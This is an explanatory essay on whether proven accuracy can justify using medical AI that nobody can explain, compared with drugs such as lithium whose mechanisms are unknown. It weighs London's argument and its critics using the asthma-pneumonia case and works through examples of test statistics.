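# Unexplained Drugs and Unexplained AI: Can Validated Accuracy Replace Explanation?

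## The question and the terms it needs

Medicine has long relied on treatments that nobody fully understands. Doctors prescribed aspirin for generations before anyone could explain how it relieves pain, and they still cannot say with confidence why lithium steadies mood. Hospitals now also use artificial intelligence (AI) systems whose results they can check but whose workings they cannot follow. Both are black boxes, meaning that the people who rely on them can observe their results but do not understand how they work. The unknown part is the mechanism of action for a drug, which is the biological process that produces its effect, and for an AI system it is how the system turns the data it receives into its output.

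In 2020 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose research helped to found modern AI, asked whether a patient should prefer a black-box AI surgeon that cures 90% of its patients or a human surgeon who cures 80%. *Stop comparing spells*, a defence of reasoning from mechanisms in medicine, similarly asks whether doctors should refuse an algorithm that can predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, merely because its workings are obscure. It answers that, pragmatically, they often should not, and that this way of framing the question is too simple.

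Researchers have put similar choices to the public. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 participants, who liked AI they could understand but put accuracy first. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* describes two citizens' juries in the UK, each with 18 members who deliberated for five days. The jurors compared three AI systems that differed in accuracy and explainability. They favoured accuracy in the healthcare scenarios but gave explainability equal or greater weight in the others. As in Hinton's question, the jurors were told how accurate each system was before they chose.

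### What the two cure rates assume

Choosing the AI surgeon based on these cure rates assumes that the rates are known. They are estimated by counting patients, and small samples can mislead. Suppose each surgeon had operated on 50 people, with 45 cures for the AI and 40 for the human. The usual 95% interval for the difference would run from about 4 percentage points in the human's favour to about 24 in the AI's, so the data would not show which surgeon is better. With 1,000 patients each and the same cure rates, the interval would narrow to roughly 7 to 13 points in the AI's favour. Somebody must also have defined what counts as a cure and checked that the human surgeon did not get harder cases.

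Surgical robots are a long way from providing a cure rate for an AI surgeon. Axel Krieger, who led work on a robot that performs steps of gallbladder surgery, told Science Friday that his team wanted to demonstrate feasibility and did not compare the robot very thoroughly with expert surgeons. UC San Diego's *Surgeons use teleoperated humanoid robots to perform live surgery, a world first* describes the first operations by humanoid robots, which a team reported in July 2026. These were two surgeries in a preclinical trial, and people controlled the robots remotely.

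The patient also has to believe that the people in the count resembled her. An overall rate of 90% could be an average of 95% for the eight in nine patients with early-stage disease and 50% for the rest. If the human surgeon's rate is 80% at every stage, a patient with late-stage disease should choose the human.

She also has to believe that the rate will hold next year. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, lists ordinary changes that can make a medical model malfunction: a hospital labels its data differently, treats a different mix of patients, or takes its images with different cameras. This is called distribution shift, a difference between the cases used to build or test a model and the cases it is later used on. It can happen between hospitals, or within one hospital that buys a new scanner.

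Hinton's AI operates on people, but most medical AI does not. The physician David Naylor, who joined Hinton in urging doctors to adopt the technology, points out in the University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives* that most of these tools are diagnostic tests or predictive indices. Their builders can report how often a tool is right, but a diagnostic tool that is right 90% of the time does not have a 90% cure rate, because accuracy doesn't measure how many patients get better as a result.

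### How a neural network learns, and why nobody can read its reasons

Most of the systems in dispute are neural networks. Take one that reads mammograms, X-ray images of the breast. To a computer an image is a long list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. The network passes these numbers through layers of small calculations. Each unit in a layer, which engineers call a neuron by loose analogy with the brain, takes the numbers x₁, x₂ and so on from the layer before it, multiplies each by a number called a weight, and adds up the products together with a constant called the bias. It then applies a simple rule to the total, commonly one that turns negative totals into zero:

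output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The next layer does the same with these outputs. The last layer turns its inputs into a score between 0 and 1, which the builders want to be high for images that contain cancer.

The weights start out random, so the first scores are worthless. The builders feed in images whose correct answers they know, for instance from biopsies. After each batch, a program measures how far the scores were from the correct answers. It works out whether increasing or decreasing each weight slightly would have reduced the error, then shifts every weight a little in the direction that would have. Over many thousands of rounds, the scores come to match the known answers. The builders then freeze the weights and try the network on a test set, which consists of images not used in training. The network's validated accuracy is how often it is right on such unseen cases, for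 a stated task and population.

Nobody in this process wrote down a rule about tumours. The builders know the network's layout, the training procedure and the value of every weight, but none of those weights is a rule that ragged edges suggest cancer. Whatever the network has learned about edges is spread across many weights, each of which also contributes to other things. A school friend's talk of holograms got Hinton interested early on in a similar idea, that a memory is distributed over the whole brain, as he told WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*.

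Grote traces the difficulty to several causes. One is size, since deep networks (those with many layers) can have billions of weights and biases, together called parameters. Another is that the builders put no explicit medical knowledge into the model, so a doctor won't find familiar concepts inside it. The calculation is also nonlinear, meaning that the effect of one pixel on the score depends on the values of other pixels, so nobody can explain a score by adding up separate contributions. The network may also rely on cues that a doctor would not choose. Grote reports that image networks tend to rely on texture, such as the lighting of a medical image, while people rely on shape, such as the outline of a tumour. Experimenters discovered this by observing how the networks behaved on test images.

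Builders partly understand their networks. Shen, in *When the Machine Learns Too Well*, quotes Hinton as saying on *60 Minutes* that people have a good rough idea of what a network is doing, but that once it gets complicated they do not know what is going on "any more than we know what's going on in your brain".

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who builds models that people can understand, told Quanta Magazine (2023) that a predictive model may be a black box because it is too complicated for any human to understand or because it is a trade secret. A company can remove the secrecy by publishing its model, but a complicated model would still be hard to understand. A hospital that received all the weights of a deep network would learn little about why the network flagged a particular scan.

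### Three things people call an explanation

*Ethics of artificial intelligence in embryo assessment* notes that writers on AI use "transparency", "interpretability" and "explainability" in varying and sometimes contradictory ways. An example helps to separate their possible meanings. Prindle Institute (2020) imagines a patient whose doctor tells her she has cancer. She asks why the doctor thinks so, and the doctor has no answer, because the diagnosis came from a system that gives no reasons. She could be asking for several different things.

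She might want to know how the model works as a whole, that is, which features of any mammogram raise or lower the score and how they combine. The philosopher Kathleen Creel, whose classification Grote adopts, calls the lack of this knowledge functional opacity. An interpretable model is less functionally opaque because it is simple or structured enough that people can follow how it reaches its output. A scoring sheet that adds two points for a lump and one for a family history is about as interpretable as a model can be.

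Or she might want to know why the model gave this output for her image. Creel calls the lack of this knowledge run opacity, where a run is a single use of the model. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* refers to this kind of opacity when it describes black-box tools as unable to explain the exact pathway from input to output and the weight given to each factor. One partial remedy is a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the output and which only approximates what the model did. In Grote's invented example, a model predicts that a patient in intensive care will suffer kidney failure, and the method attributes the prediction 25% to advanced age, 20% to high blood pressure, 15% to high creatinine (a waste product that the kidneys normally clear) and the remainder to other factors. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* describes such methods as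 a kind of reverse engineering.

But she most likely wants to know what justifies acting on the result. Her doctor might tell her that the model found nine in ten cancers when a hospital tested it on women her age, that a radiologist has looked at the same image and agrees, and that a biopsy will show whether she has cancer at little risk. All of this helps her decide what to do next without describing how the network works internally.

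Justification is also disputed. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) ask when a physician may trust an opaque system. A summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute distinguishes trusting that an output is true from trusting it enough to act on it. According to the summary, the paper concludes that even a reliable algorithm's output should rarely be a sufficient reason for a diagnosis or treatment, because the physician still has to interpret it in light of the patient's situation. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) instead holds that reasons must be considerations the other person can recognise as relevant. On this account, a black box's deliberations arguably do not qualify, because nobody can follow or evaluate them.

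These meanings are distinct in practice. A doctor can have excellent evidence that a model is reliable without knowing which pixels changed the score. Even a doctor who does know which pixels changed it may have no evidence that scores of this sort correlate with cancer.

### What "accurate" means

Evidence of reliability usually comes as two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. Suppose a hospital uses a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity to screen 1,000 women, 10 of whom have breast cancer.

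| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags the scan | 9 | 99 | 108 |
| Model clears the scan | 1 | 891 | 892 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The model is right about 900 of 1,000 women, an accuracy of 90%. Yet only 9 of the 108 women it flags have cancer, about one in twelve. A program that cleared every scan would be right about 990 women but find no cancers, so overall accuracy on its own is a poor guide when the condition is rare. How often a flag is right also depends on how common cancer is among the patients tested. In a specialist clinic where half of 1,000 patients have cancer, the same model with the same sensitivity and specificity would flag 450 women correctly and 50 wrongly, so a flag would be right nine times in ten.

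Sensitivity and specificity also depend on the cut-off that people choose for the network's score, above which a scan counts as suspicious. A lower cut-off catches more cancers but raises more false alarms. Researchers therefore often plot the true-positive rate (sensitivity) against the false-positive rate (one minus specificity) for every possible cut-off and report the area under the curve. *“Just” accuracy?*, following the cardiologist Eric Topol, gives this as the standard way to express how accurate a medical network is. The area is the probability that a randomly chosen woman with cancer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen woman without it, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Because the area summarises all the cut-offs, a hospital still needs the sensitivity and specificity at the one it will use.

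### Narrow models and general-purpose models

The counts in such a table require a fixed task, and a narrow medical model has one. Undark's *Unpacking the Black Box in Artificial Intelligence for Medicine* describes a model in the mammography programme at Massachusetts General Hospital that helps detect dense breast tissue, a risk factor for cancer. It takes one kind of input and performs one task. Lehman, of the same programme, and the computer scientist Regina Barzilay built another model that predicts a woman's risk of developing breast cancer. That task has different right answers, so the second model needs its own test.

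A general-purpose model is one that people can use for many tasks its developer did not list in advance. The main examples are large language models, which produce text in reply to text. They too are neural networks, and their builders adjust the weights in the same way, at first mostly by having the model predict the next word in enormous quantities of writing. Hinton told One Decision's *The AI threat no one knows how to stop* that such a model associates each word with a big feature vector, a long list of numbers, and that all its knowledge is in how those features should interact. According to MIT Sloan, Hinton said of GPT-4, a model from 2023, that such systems have far fewer connections than a human brain yet hold a thousand times as much knowledge as a person.

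A doctor can ask one of these models to summarise a patient's record, suggest a diagnosis or check a dose, and the patient can ask the same model whether to stop taking their pills. Sensitivity and specificity can be calculated for one of these jobs, once someone has fixed how users will put the question and what counts as a correct answer, but not for the model as a whole.

Some writers cite drugs as a precedent for using unexplained AI. *Applications of machine learning to undifferentiated chest pain in the emergency department*, a review of diagnostic models, notes that emergency physicians routinely prescribe medicines with unclear mechanisms but robust data on safety and efficacy. It suggests that a model proven accurate and safe in a wide variety of circumstances might likewise be accepted as a black box. Other writers make the argument more firmly and apply it more widely. They hold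 that doctors are right to use treatments they cannot fully explain, provided that good evidence shows the treatments work, and that people may therefore use an AI system of validated accuracy without an explanation of how it reaches its outputs.

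## The argument from unexplained drugs to unexplained AI

The philosopher Alex John London gave this argument its best-known form in 2019. He starts from the old idea that people trust experts partly because experts can explain why their advice is right. In Aristotle's account of medicine, an empiric has learned from experience that chicken keeps people healthy but cannot say why. A theorist knows that lean meat is healthy but not that chicken is lean. Someone with both kinds of knowledge can prescribe chicken and explain the prescription. Aristotle thought that anyone who could have only one kind should choose the empiric's, because experience alone often gets better results than theory alone.

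London's modern example of a complete science is structural engineering. Engineers who design a bridge know the properties of the site and the materials, and can calculate how the structure will behave under its loads to within a useful margin of error. The models that tell them the bridge will stand also let them explain why. Doctors are rarely in this position, and London's argument depends on the difference. It can be set out in steps:

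1. Explanations make an expert's decisions more reliable when they draw on well-established knowledge of causes, as in structural engineering.
2. Medicine's knowledge of causes is incomplete. Doctors used aspirin and lithium for decades because they saw that these drugs worked, and much of their own judgement is just as hard to explain.
3. Where knowledge of causes is incomplete, careful testing is better evidence that something works than a theory of why it should.
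4. Some AI systems that nobody can explain prove more accurate in tests than the alternatives.
5. Choosing a less accurate alternative harms patients, unless it brings a benefit that makes up for the loss.

The conclusion is that medicine should not require every AI system to be explainable or interpretable, and that doctors may use an opaque system for the specific tasks on which testing has shown it to be reliable.

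London's argument depends mostly on the claim that testing is better evidence than theory, which he supports with cases in which a good explanation misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less aggressive operations because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that this was false. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, but stopped early because these people were developing cancer and dying more often than the comparison group. London adds that about nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval. These cases show that a plausible explanation can't replace a test. An explanation might still add something once a treatment has passed its test, but London's argument allows for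 that, because he opposes only a blanket requirement for explanation.

London also makes a less familiar point about doctors' own judgement. Patients often differ from the people in trials, so a doctor adjusts for age, other illnesses and many other factors. She may not be able to say which information she used, and nobody may know whether an equally qualified colleague would have reached the same view. London describes her as relying on associations stored in the neural network in her head, which other people cannot inspect. He thinks a computer model has an advantage because researchers can measure its accuracy more easily and improve it step by step.

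London writes that a blanket preference for simpler models is "simply a lethal prejudice" unless there is assurance that other benefits offset the risk to patients. Suppose 10,000 people with a treatable cancer are screened. A model with 90% sensitivity misses 1,000 of them, and a model with 85% sensitivity misses 1,500. Choosing the second model only because doctors can follow it would mean a late diagnosis for 500 more people. But this criticism applies only when the simpler model is less accurate, which turned out not to be the case in the most famous example in this debate.

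### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, researchers at several institutions tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues described the project in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an area under the curve of 0.86 on one set of patients, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up a weighted score for the patient's features. The project's researchers also trained a system that produced readable rules, including one that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients.

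The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than patients without asthma. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have turned away asthmatic patients, who did well only because hospitals admitted them. The team reasoned that if the rule-based system had learned this pattern, the neural networks certainly had too.

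The team knew how to fix the asthma problem in the networks, for instance by retraining them without asthmatic patients. They rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else might need fixing. For example, pregnant women might also have received aggressive treatment, and the networks might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers the risk, but they could correct that by changing one weight.

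Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with data on 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 had died, and a newer kind of interpretable model. It gives each patient a score:

score = baseline + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + terms for a few pairs of features

Each f is a curve that doctors can look at. The curve for age, for example, shows how much the model adds to or subtracts from the score at every age from 18 to 106. The model then turns the score into a probability of death, 1/(1 + e^(−score)). A score of −2.2 means a risk of about 10%, and a feature that adds one point raises the risk to about 23%. This model also learned that asthma lowers the risk, as do chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two patterns the 1990s study had not recognised. Doctors who distrust one of these terms can delete it or redraw it without changing the others. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical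 Applications Such As Health Care* adds that the old neural network had probably learned the chest pain pattern too, without anyone knowing.

The interpretable model had an area under the curve of 0.857, the highest of the five methods compared. Logistic regression had 0.843. The differences are small, and the 1990s networks had done about as well on these patients, but in this case doctors could have a readable model without giving up accuracy. This may be easier with hospital records, which come as named features such as age and asthma, than with the pixels of a scan. Grote, who favours interpretable models, concedes that very simple designs may not be feasible in clinical medicine.

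London draws a different lesson from the asthma rule. The records show how often patients die when they receive the care that hospitals normally provide. The low score for asthmatic patients predicts this correctly, and a hospital could use such scores to find patients who need more than the usual care. The score is misleading only when someone uses it to decide who needs care at all. The data can't settle that for asthmatic patients, and probably not for many others, because treatment affected everyone's outcome. London concludes that developers should work out which decision their data can support, test the model on that decision, and restrict it to that use. He also warns that people can mistake the associations in a readable model for causes. Caruana (2022) takes a similar view in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, where he says that the pneumonia model is good for health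 insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

Both sides recognize the danger but differ over how to catch it. A test on unseen records would have missed it. The asthmatic patients in the test set had also received intensive care and survived, so giving them low risk scores would have made the model look more accurate. A trial in which the model decided whom to admit might have exposed the problem, but only by sending asthmatic patients home. The readable rule exposed it before anyone was at risk. London could correctly reply that a researcher who asked how hospitals had treated these patients would have found the problem without reading any model, but the researcher would have had to think of asking about asthma, chest pain, pregnancy and whatever else doctors treat aggressively. The case supports London's insistence on a defined use and also gives developers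 a good reason to inspect a model before a trial when they can.

### The conditions London attaches

London proposes that regulators limit each AI system to the tasks on which researchers have validated it. He compares this to a drug's indication, the condition and patient group for which the drug is approved. He wants developers to state the validated uses clearly, and he wants likely but untested uses to be discouraged. Developers should also look for the circumstances in which the system becomes unreliable, and test it on several data sets that reflect the variety of real hospitals.

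Before doctors use the system, London wants a prospective trial, which follows patients forward from the start of the study. The trial should compare the system with standard care on clinically meaningful outcomes (endpoints), such as survival. Agreement with a radiologist's reading is not obviously such an outcome. If people already do the same task, researchers should compare their accuracy with the machine's. Hospitals should keep auditing the system after they adopt it, because patients and practices change.

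A network that had scored 0.86 on old pneumonia records would satisfy almost none of this. London's conclusion is therefore much narrower than "accuracy is enough", and a company that cites him to support a model with a good test score but no trial leaves out his conditions. Those conditions also limit his argument to tasks that can be specified in advance. The argument could support using a language model to check drug doses, once a trial had tested it on that task, but not using it to answer whatever patients ask.

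### Related versions

Other writers use the same comparison to defend somewhat different conclusions. Topol (2019), in *Deep Medicine*, observes that doctors treat severe depression with electroconvulsive therapy without knowing how it works. He says patients accept such black boxes as long as they feel better or have good outcomes. Topol then asks whether people should treat algorithms the same way, although Hatherley (2023), in *Data over dialogue*, calls him arguably the foremost advocate of AI in medicine. Topol's examples establish a precedent, and London adds that one reason to follow it is that theories in medicine are often wrong.

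McCoy and colleagues compare explaining an AI model with reasoning from mechanisms in medicine, which evidence-based medicine ranks below trial results. They conclude that explanations are valuable only as a means to better performance and trust, and they call for better empirical methods for evaluating systems that nobody can explain. Someone who holds this view can still ask for an explanation whenever it would improve performance.

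Durán and Jongsma defend computational reliabilism, which applies reliabilism to algorithms. Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, whether or not the believer can say how the process works. Grote lists the four kinds of evidence they accept: verification and validation, checks that the algorithm is robust, its record of success and failure in earlier use, and expert knowledge. He calls them process reliabilists because they look at how developers built and checked the algorithm. London is an outcome reliabilist because he looks at what happens to patients. Grote finds the four conditions too vague as they stand. He also objects to their formal definition, on which a reliable algorithm is more likely to be right than an unreliable one, because an algorithm only slightly better than a poor one would qualify.

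Durán and Jongsma also argue that transparency cannot give doctors a reason to trust a black box. Suppose a second program displays the variables that supposedly led a black box to diagnose skin cancer. The doctor then needs a reason to believe the second program, which may itself be opaque, and a third program would raise the same problem. This is a good argument against relying on post hoc explanations alone. It is much weaker against the pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues, because the curves that doctors read are the model itself, so they don't need a second program to explain it.

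Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, states the general position in a form that is easier to test. On the Validation View, a clinician is justified in using a black box's output if the system has passed the safety and reliability standards that apply to drugs and devices. On the Explanation View, she is justified only if she receives a post hoc explanation of why the system produced the output. Both views could be false, since a clinician might need something besides validation that isn't an explanation, such as training or a second opinion. Holm accepts that validation may be enough for some decisions, but he thinks it falls short when doctor and patient are supposed to decide together.

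In *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, Blackman and Veerapen (2025) searched six databases and classified 34 publications from 25 journals over six years as supporting or opposing the view that medical AI must be explainable. They found neither a consensus nor a trend over time. The two camps were reliabilists, who follow London, and principlists, who follow the philosopher Luciano Floridi. Floridi proposed adding explicability to the four established principles of medical ethics (autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice). A count of publications can't establish which camp is right, but the review does identify a common confusion. Many writers who demand explanations assume that an unexplainable system would decide automatically, or that doctors would rely on it alone. Blackman and Veerapen find the case against autonomous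 black boxes compelling, but are much less convinced by the case against all unexplained medical AI.

### What an appeal to consistency can prove

Grote calls the reasoning behind reliabilism a consistency argument, because it applies the same standards of evidence to AI models as to other medical interventions. If a hospital prescribes lithium but rejects a well-tested AI tool solely because nobody can explain it, the argument shows that the hospital must change one of these policies or point to a relevant difference between the drug and the tool.

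The inconsistency doesn't show which policy the hospital should change. The hospital could also become consistent by demanding more understanding of its drugs. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) lean this way in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, where they say that medicine's present tolerance of unexplained treatments may itself be a problem. London has an answer, because he has argued separately that patients suffer when doctors put explanations ahead of testing. A hospital that withdrew lithium until somebody explained how it works would be making that mistake.

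A consistency argument also cannot show that any particular AI tool is good enough. It can show at most that the tool should meet the same standard as the drug, and developers still have to produce evidence that it does. They may also need different evidence, since Grote doubts that a model's trial results carry over to new hospitals as well as a drug's do.

The hospital's remaining option is to find a relevant difference. Grote reports one that critics have proposed between machines and people. They argue that when a machine malfunctions, the fault goes back to somebody's design choices, so it must be possible to examine the technical details. This is a fair reply to London's remarks about the neural network in the doctor's head, since nobody designed that network. Other critics have looked for a difference between how doctors use drugs and how they would use AI.

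### Chan on prescribing lithium

Chan argues in *Black-box assisted medical decisions* (2023) that the comparison with lithium fails because it confuses not knowing how a treatment works with not knowing why it is recommended for a particular patient. A doctor who prescribes lithium doesn't know how it works in the brain, but she does know why she is prescribing it. Her patient has unstable moods, and she knows, or can look up, how often lithium helped in trials and the participants' age and sex. When a black box recommends a treatment, she may learn its estimated chance of success but not which facts about her patient strongly influenced the recommendation.

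Chan considers the reply that once the system has named a treatment, the doctor can read the trials of that treatment and decide for herself. He agrees, and has no objection to AI as a "co-pilot", which he compares to a spellchecker that points out a mistake the writer can then see for herself. He also permits black boxes for patients whose situation is dire and who have little to lose. But he opposes the use that makes the technology most attractive, in which a system combines scraps of evidence from enormous data sets and recommends a treatment that no trial has tested for the patient's condition, leaving the doctor nothing to check the recommendation against.

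Blackman and Veerapen reply that a doctor can compare her patient with the people whose data trained the model, just as she compares him with the people in a lithium trial. If the developers publish the demographics of the training data, she can see whether patients of his age or ethnicity were well represented. This comparison doesn't tell her which factors the model weighed in his case, so it doesn't fully answer Chan's objection. London would also question whether she knows her own reasons as well as Chan supposes, because she often can't say what led her to adjust a treatment.

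How much the objection matters seems to depend on what the AI does. If researchers have tested a diagnostic model on similar patients, the doctor knows roughly what she knows about lithium, namely that it works well for patients like hers. She knows much less about a system that invents treatment plans. Under London's conditions, doctors could not use such a system until a trial had tested its recommendations, and even a successful trial would show only that patients do better on average when doctors follow them.

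Chan's alternative also has a drawback. Grote describes models that predict kidney failure from patient records far better than clinicians can, because so many factors are relevant. A doctor could rarely confirm such a prediction independently before the kidneys began to fail. If she may act only on predictions she can confirm, she has to ignore many of the warnings that make the model useful.

### Machines that only specialists may operate

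Cinà and colleagues reject the comparison for a different reason, arguing that AI is more like a radiography machine than a pill. Patients can take a pill knowing nothing about it, but only specialists may operate a radiography machine. In medicine, users of complex tools must understand something of how the tools work, because the tools can fail in ways the user needs to control.

The example supports less than it is meant to. Radiographers need to know how to position a patient, what dose to give and what a faulty image looks like. Grote points out that most clinicians could not explain how ultrasound or computed tomography works, yet they use the results every day. The comparison is therefore a better argument for training the users of AI than for explaining each output to them. It makes a stronger case for explanation when applied to manufacturers. When a scanner produces strange images,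 its engineers can trace the fault because people designed the parts to do known jobs. The developers of a neural network often can't do this, and training its operators can't make up for it.

Cinà and colleagues are more persuasive when they call the choice between trials and explanations a false dichotomy. Trials are slow and expensive, and many fail. If an explanation reveals that a model relies on something clinically implausible, developers can drop the model before enrolling any patients. The team that found the asthma rule did much the same. London can accept this because he opposes a rule that every model must be explainable, and developers can look inside a model where possible without such a rule.

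### A treatment and a piece of advice

Lithium acts on the body once a patient swallows it, but a diagnosis has no effect until someone acts on it. Blackman and Veerapen quote critics who say that the case for accuracy overlooks this step. Doctors respond to an algorithm differently from the way they respond to their own judgement or a colleague's, so a more accurate model may not lead to healthier patients. This is a serious objection to relying on test scores. London's conditions largely answer it, since a trial that measures patients' health tests the doctor and the model together.

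Holm takes the difference further by imagining a patient, Hannah, who might think a treatment very bad because it would end an activity she cares about a great deal. What is best for her depends partly on her values, so no statistical output can settle it, however accurate the system. The same is true of lithium. A trial can show how often lithium steadies people's moods, but Hannah still has to decide whether that is worth the side effects.

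The problem is harder when the AI recommends a treatment, because the recommendation may already reflect a trade-off the patient did not choose. Holm discusses a case in which an opaque system ranks the options for a woman with breast cancer and puts the removal of both breasts first. Her doctor can tell her that the system is very accurate and what side effects to expect, but not why it ranked this option first. Chan, citing the bioethicist Rosalind McDougall, notes that a system might put a longer life ahead of less suffering without the patient knowing. Its developers could at least tell the patient which outcome they trained it to favour, without explaining how the network works.

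## How much medicine knows about treatments it cannot fully explain

The argument from drugs to AI assumes that medicine routinely uses treatments it cannot explain. Aspirin, the usual first example, has been explained since 1971, when the pharmacologist John Vane showed that it blocks the body's production of prostaglandins, which contribute to pain and inflammation. Lithium is still a fair example. The number of others depends on what counts as an explanation.

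### Counting the unexplained drugs

Lewis, in *Mystery Mechanisms*, quotes the pharmaceutical chemist Peter Imming as saying that not many drugs would be left if doctors threw out all those whose molecular mechanism is unknown. Published estimates are much lower than his remark suggests. In *Identifying mechanism-of-action targets for drugs and probes*, Gregori-Puigjané, Setola and colleagues (2012) checked earlier estimates that 7% of approved drugs had no known primary target (the molecule in the body a drug acts on to produce its benefit) and that up to 18% had no well-defined mechanism.

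The researchers began with 1,382 approved drugs in a public database, which listed no primary target for 127. They set aside 49 of these, mostly diagnostic agents, drugs for use on the skin, and drugs that act on something other than a protein. A program compared the remaining 78 with the molecules known to bind to each of more than 2,500 targets, because chemically similar molecules often bind to the same protein. The team then searched the literature for evidence of the predicted targets and for others the program had missed. After the database's curators had also updated it, only 13 drugs still lacked a sensible target, about 1% of the total. In a separate list of 1,431 drugs approved worldwide, the number without one fell from 352 to a little over 40. In most cases, the target was already known but missing from the database.

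The count dates from 2012, so it omits every drug approved since. Those drugs should be less likely to lack a known target, because companies now usually start by choosing one. However, Gregori-Puigjané and colleagues note that 37% of first-in-class drugs still come from tests of what a compound does to cells or animals. They also found that a recorded target can be wrong. Pharmacologists had long accepted that benzquinamide, a nausea drug, acts on histamine and muscarinic receptors. In the team's tests, it had almost no effect on either but did bind to dopamine receptors, an established target for treating nausea.

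Knowing a drug's target is also different from knowing its mechanism. Calcium carbonate has no protein target, but researchers know it relieves heartburn by neutralising acid. Lithium has several plausible targets but no agreed explanation. The 1% figure is therefore a poor guide to how many drugs researchers can explain from the molecule to the patient's relief. The share they cannot explain that fully must be larger, and three familiar treatments show where the gaps tend to be.

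### Lithium, paracetamol and anaesthesia

Strong evidence supports lithium as a treatment for bipolar disorder. *Reconceptualizing bipolar disorder through an integrative biological lens* calls it the most effective mood stabiliser for preventing relapse and suicide. Lithium has been in use for three-quarters of a century, but *The Mechanisms of Lithium Action* (Sakrajda and Rybakowski, 2025) still describes its mechanisms as not fully understood.

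Researchers have proposed many theories of how lithium works. The most influential concerns inositol, a small molecule that nerve cells recycle to pass on signals. Lithium inhibits one of the recycling enzymes at about the concentration doctors aim for in a patient's blood. Overactive cells should run short of inositol first, which would explain how lithium could calm them without affecting others. *Inositol Phosphates and Synthesizing Enzymes* adds that valproate and carbamazepine, two chemically unrelated mood stabilisers, also lower inositol. A rival theory is that lithium inhibits GSK-3, an enzyme that helps regulate how easily nerve cells fire. *Lithium in Bipolar Disorder* combines the two theories and attributes the benefit to several actions inside the cell.

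*At 75 Years, Is Lithium the Gold Standard in Bipolar Disorder?* questions an older theory that lithium works by suppressing cyclic AMP, another signalling molecule. Lithium does block a cyclic AMP response in patients. But if this were how it steadies mood, researchers should have been able to develop useful drugs that act on the same pathway more precisely, and they have not. Researchers have not yet connected lithium's known effects on enzymes to its effect on mood.

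Doctors understand how paracetamol (acetaminophen) poisons people better than how it relieves pain. The liver turns a small part of each dose into a toxic by-product and neutralises it with a substance called glutathione. An overdose uses up the glutathione, and the by-product then destroys liver cells. The antidote, acetylcysteine, helps the liver make more glutathione. Paracetamol relieves pain but only weakly blocks the enzymes that aspirin blocks, and it does little for inflammation. In 2005 researchers found that the brain converts some of the drug into a compound called AM404, which acts on receptors involved in pain. In 2025 Maatuf and colleagues reported in *PNAS*, partly from experiments on rats, that AM404 also blocks the sodium channels that pain-sensing nerves outside the brain use to fire. Nobody has established how much each mechanism contributes in people.

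General anaesthesia involves several drugs, which may not all work in the same way. *Not every drug has its target*, a blog post by a self-described outsider to the field, reviews the old puzzle of why anaesthetics that dissolve more readily in fat tend to be more potent. This pattern suggests that they disturb the fatty membranes of nerve cells, because the potency of a drug that fitted a particular pocket in a protein should depend on its exact shape. But some mutations in the GABA receptor, a protein that quietens nerve cells, make it resistant to some anaesthetics, which suggests that those drugs act on the protein directly. The post leaves the question open, but the evidence for direct binding is stronger than it implies. In 2020 structural biologists published images of propofol, the most common intravenous anaesthetic, bound to pockets in this receptor. Ketamine acts mainly on a different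 receptor, so no single target explains every anaesthetic, and how any of them removes consciousness is still under study. Anaesthetists manage this uncertainty by monitoring the patient's breathing and heartbeat throughout the operation and adjusting the dose, and the drug's effect wears off when they stop giving it.

### Layers of knowledge around the gap

Doctors know a great deal about all three drugs apart from their mechanisms of action. The table lists what they know about lithium and the closest equivalents that developers know about a neural network.

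| Layer of knowledge | Lithium | Closest counterpart in a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical identity | A simple salt, the same in every tablet | The layout and every weight, which developers know exactly |
| Absorption and clearance | The gut absorbs it, and the kidneys remove it unchanged | None |
| Dose and response | Doctors measure the blood level and keep it within a narrow range | The cut-off score, which trades missed cases against false alarms |
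| Toxicity in animals | Rats develop kidney problems like those of patients | Tests on old records, which put no patient at risk |
| Interactions | Ibuprofen and some diuretics raise the blood level | Effects of new scanners, other software or users' habits, which developers mostly discover case by case |

Developers do best on the first row. But a chemist can often guess a drug's properties by comparing its structure with those of related molecules, and nobody can do the same with a network's weights.

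Doctors can anticipate harm from a drug they can't fully explain if they know how the body clears it and how its effect varies with dose. Because the kidneys clear lithium, a doctor can predict that it will build up in a patient whose kidneys are failing, even if no trial included such patients. A slightly larger dose also normally has a slightly larger effect, whereas a small change in a neural network's input can change its output completely. Finlayson and colleagues showed in *Science* in 2019 that deliberately chosen changes to an image, too small for a person to notice, could make a network classify a harmless mole as malignant.

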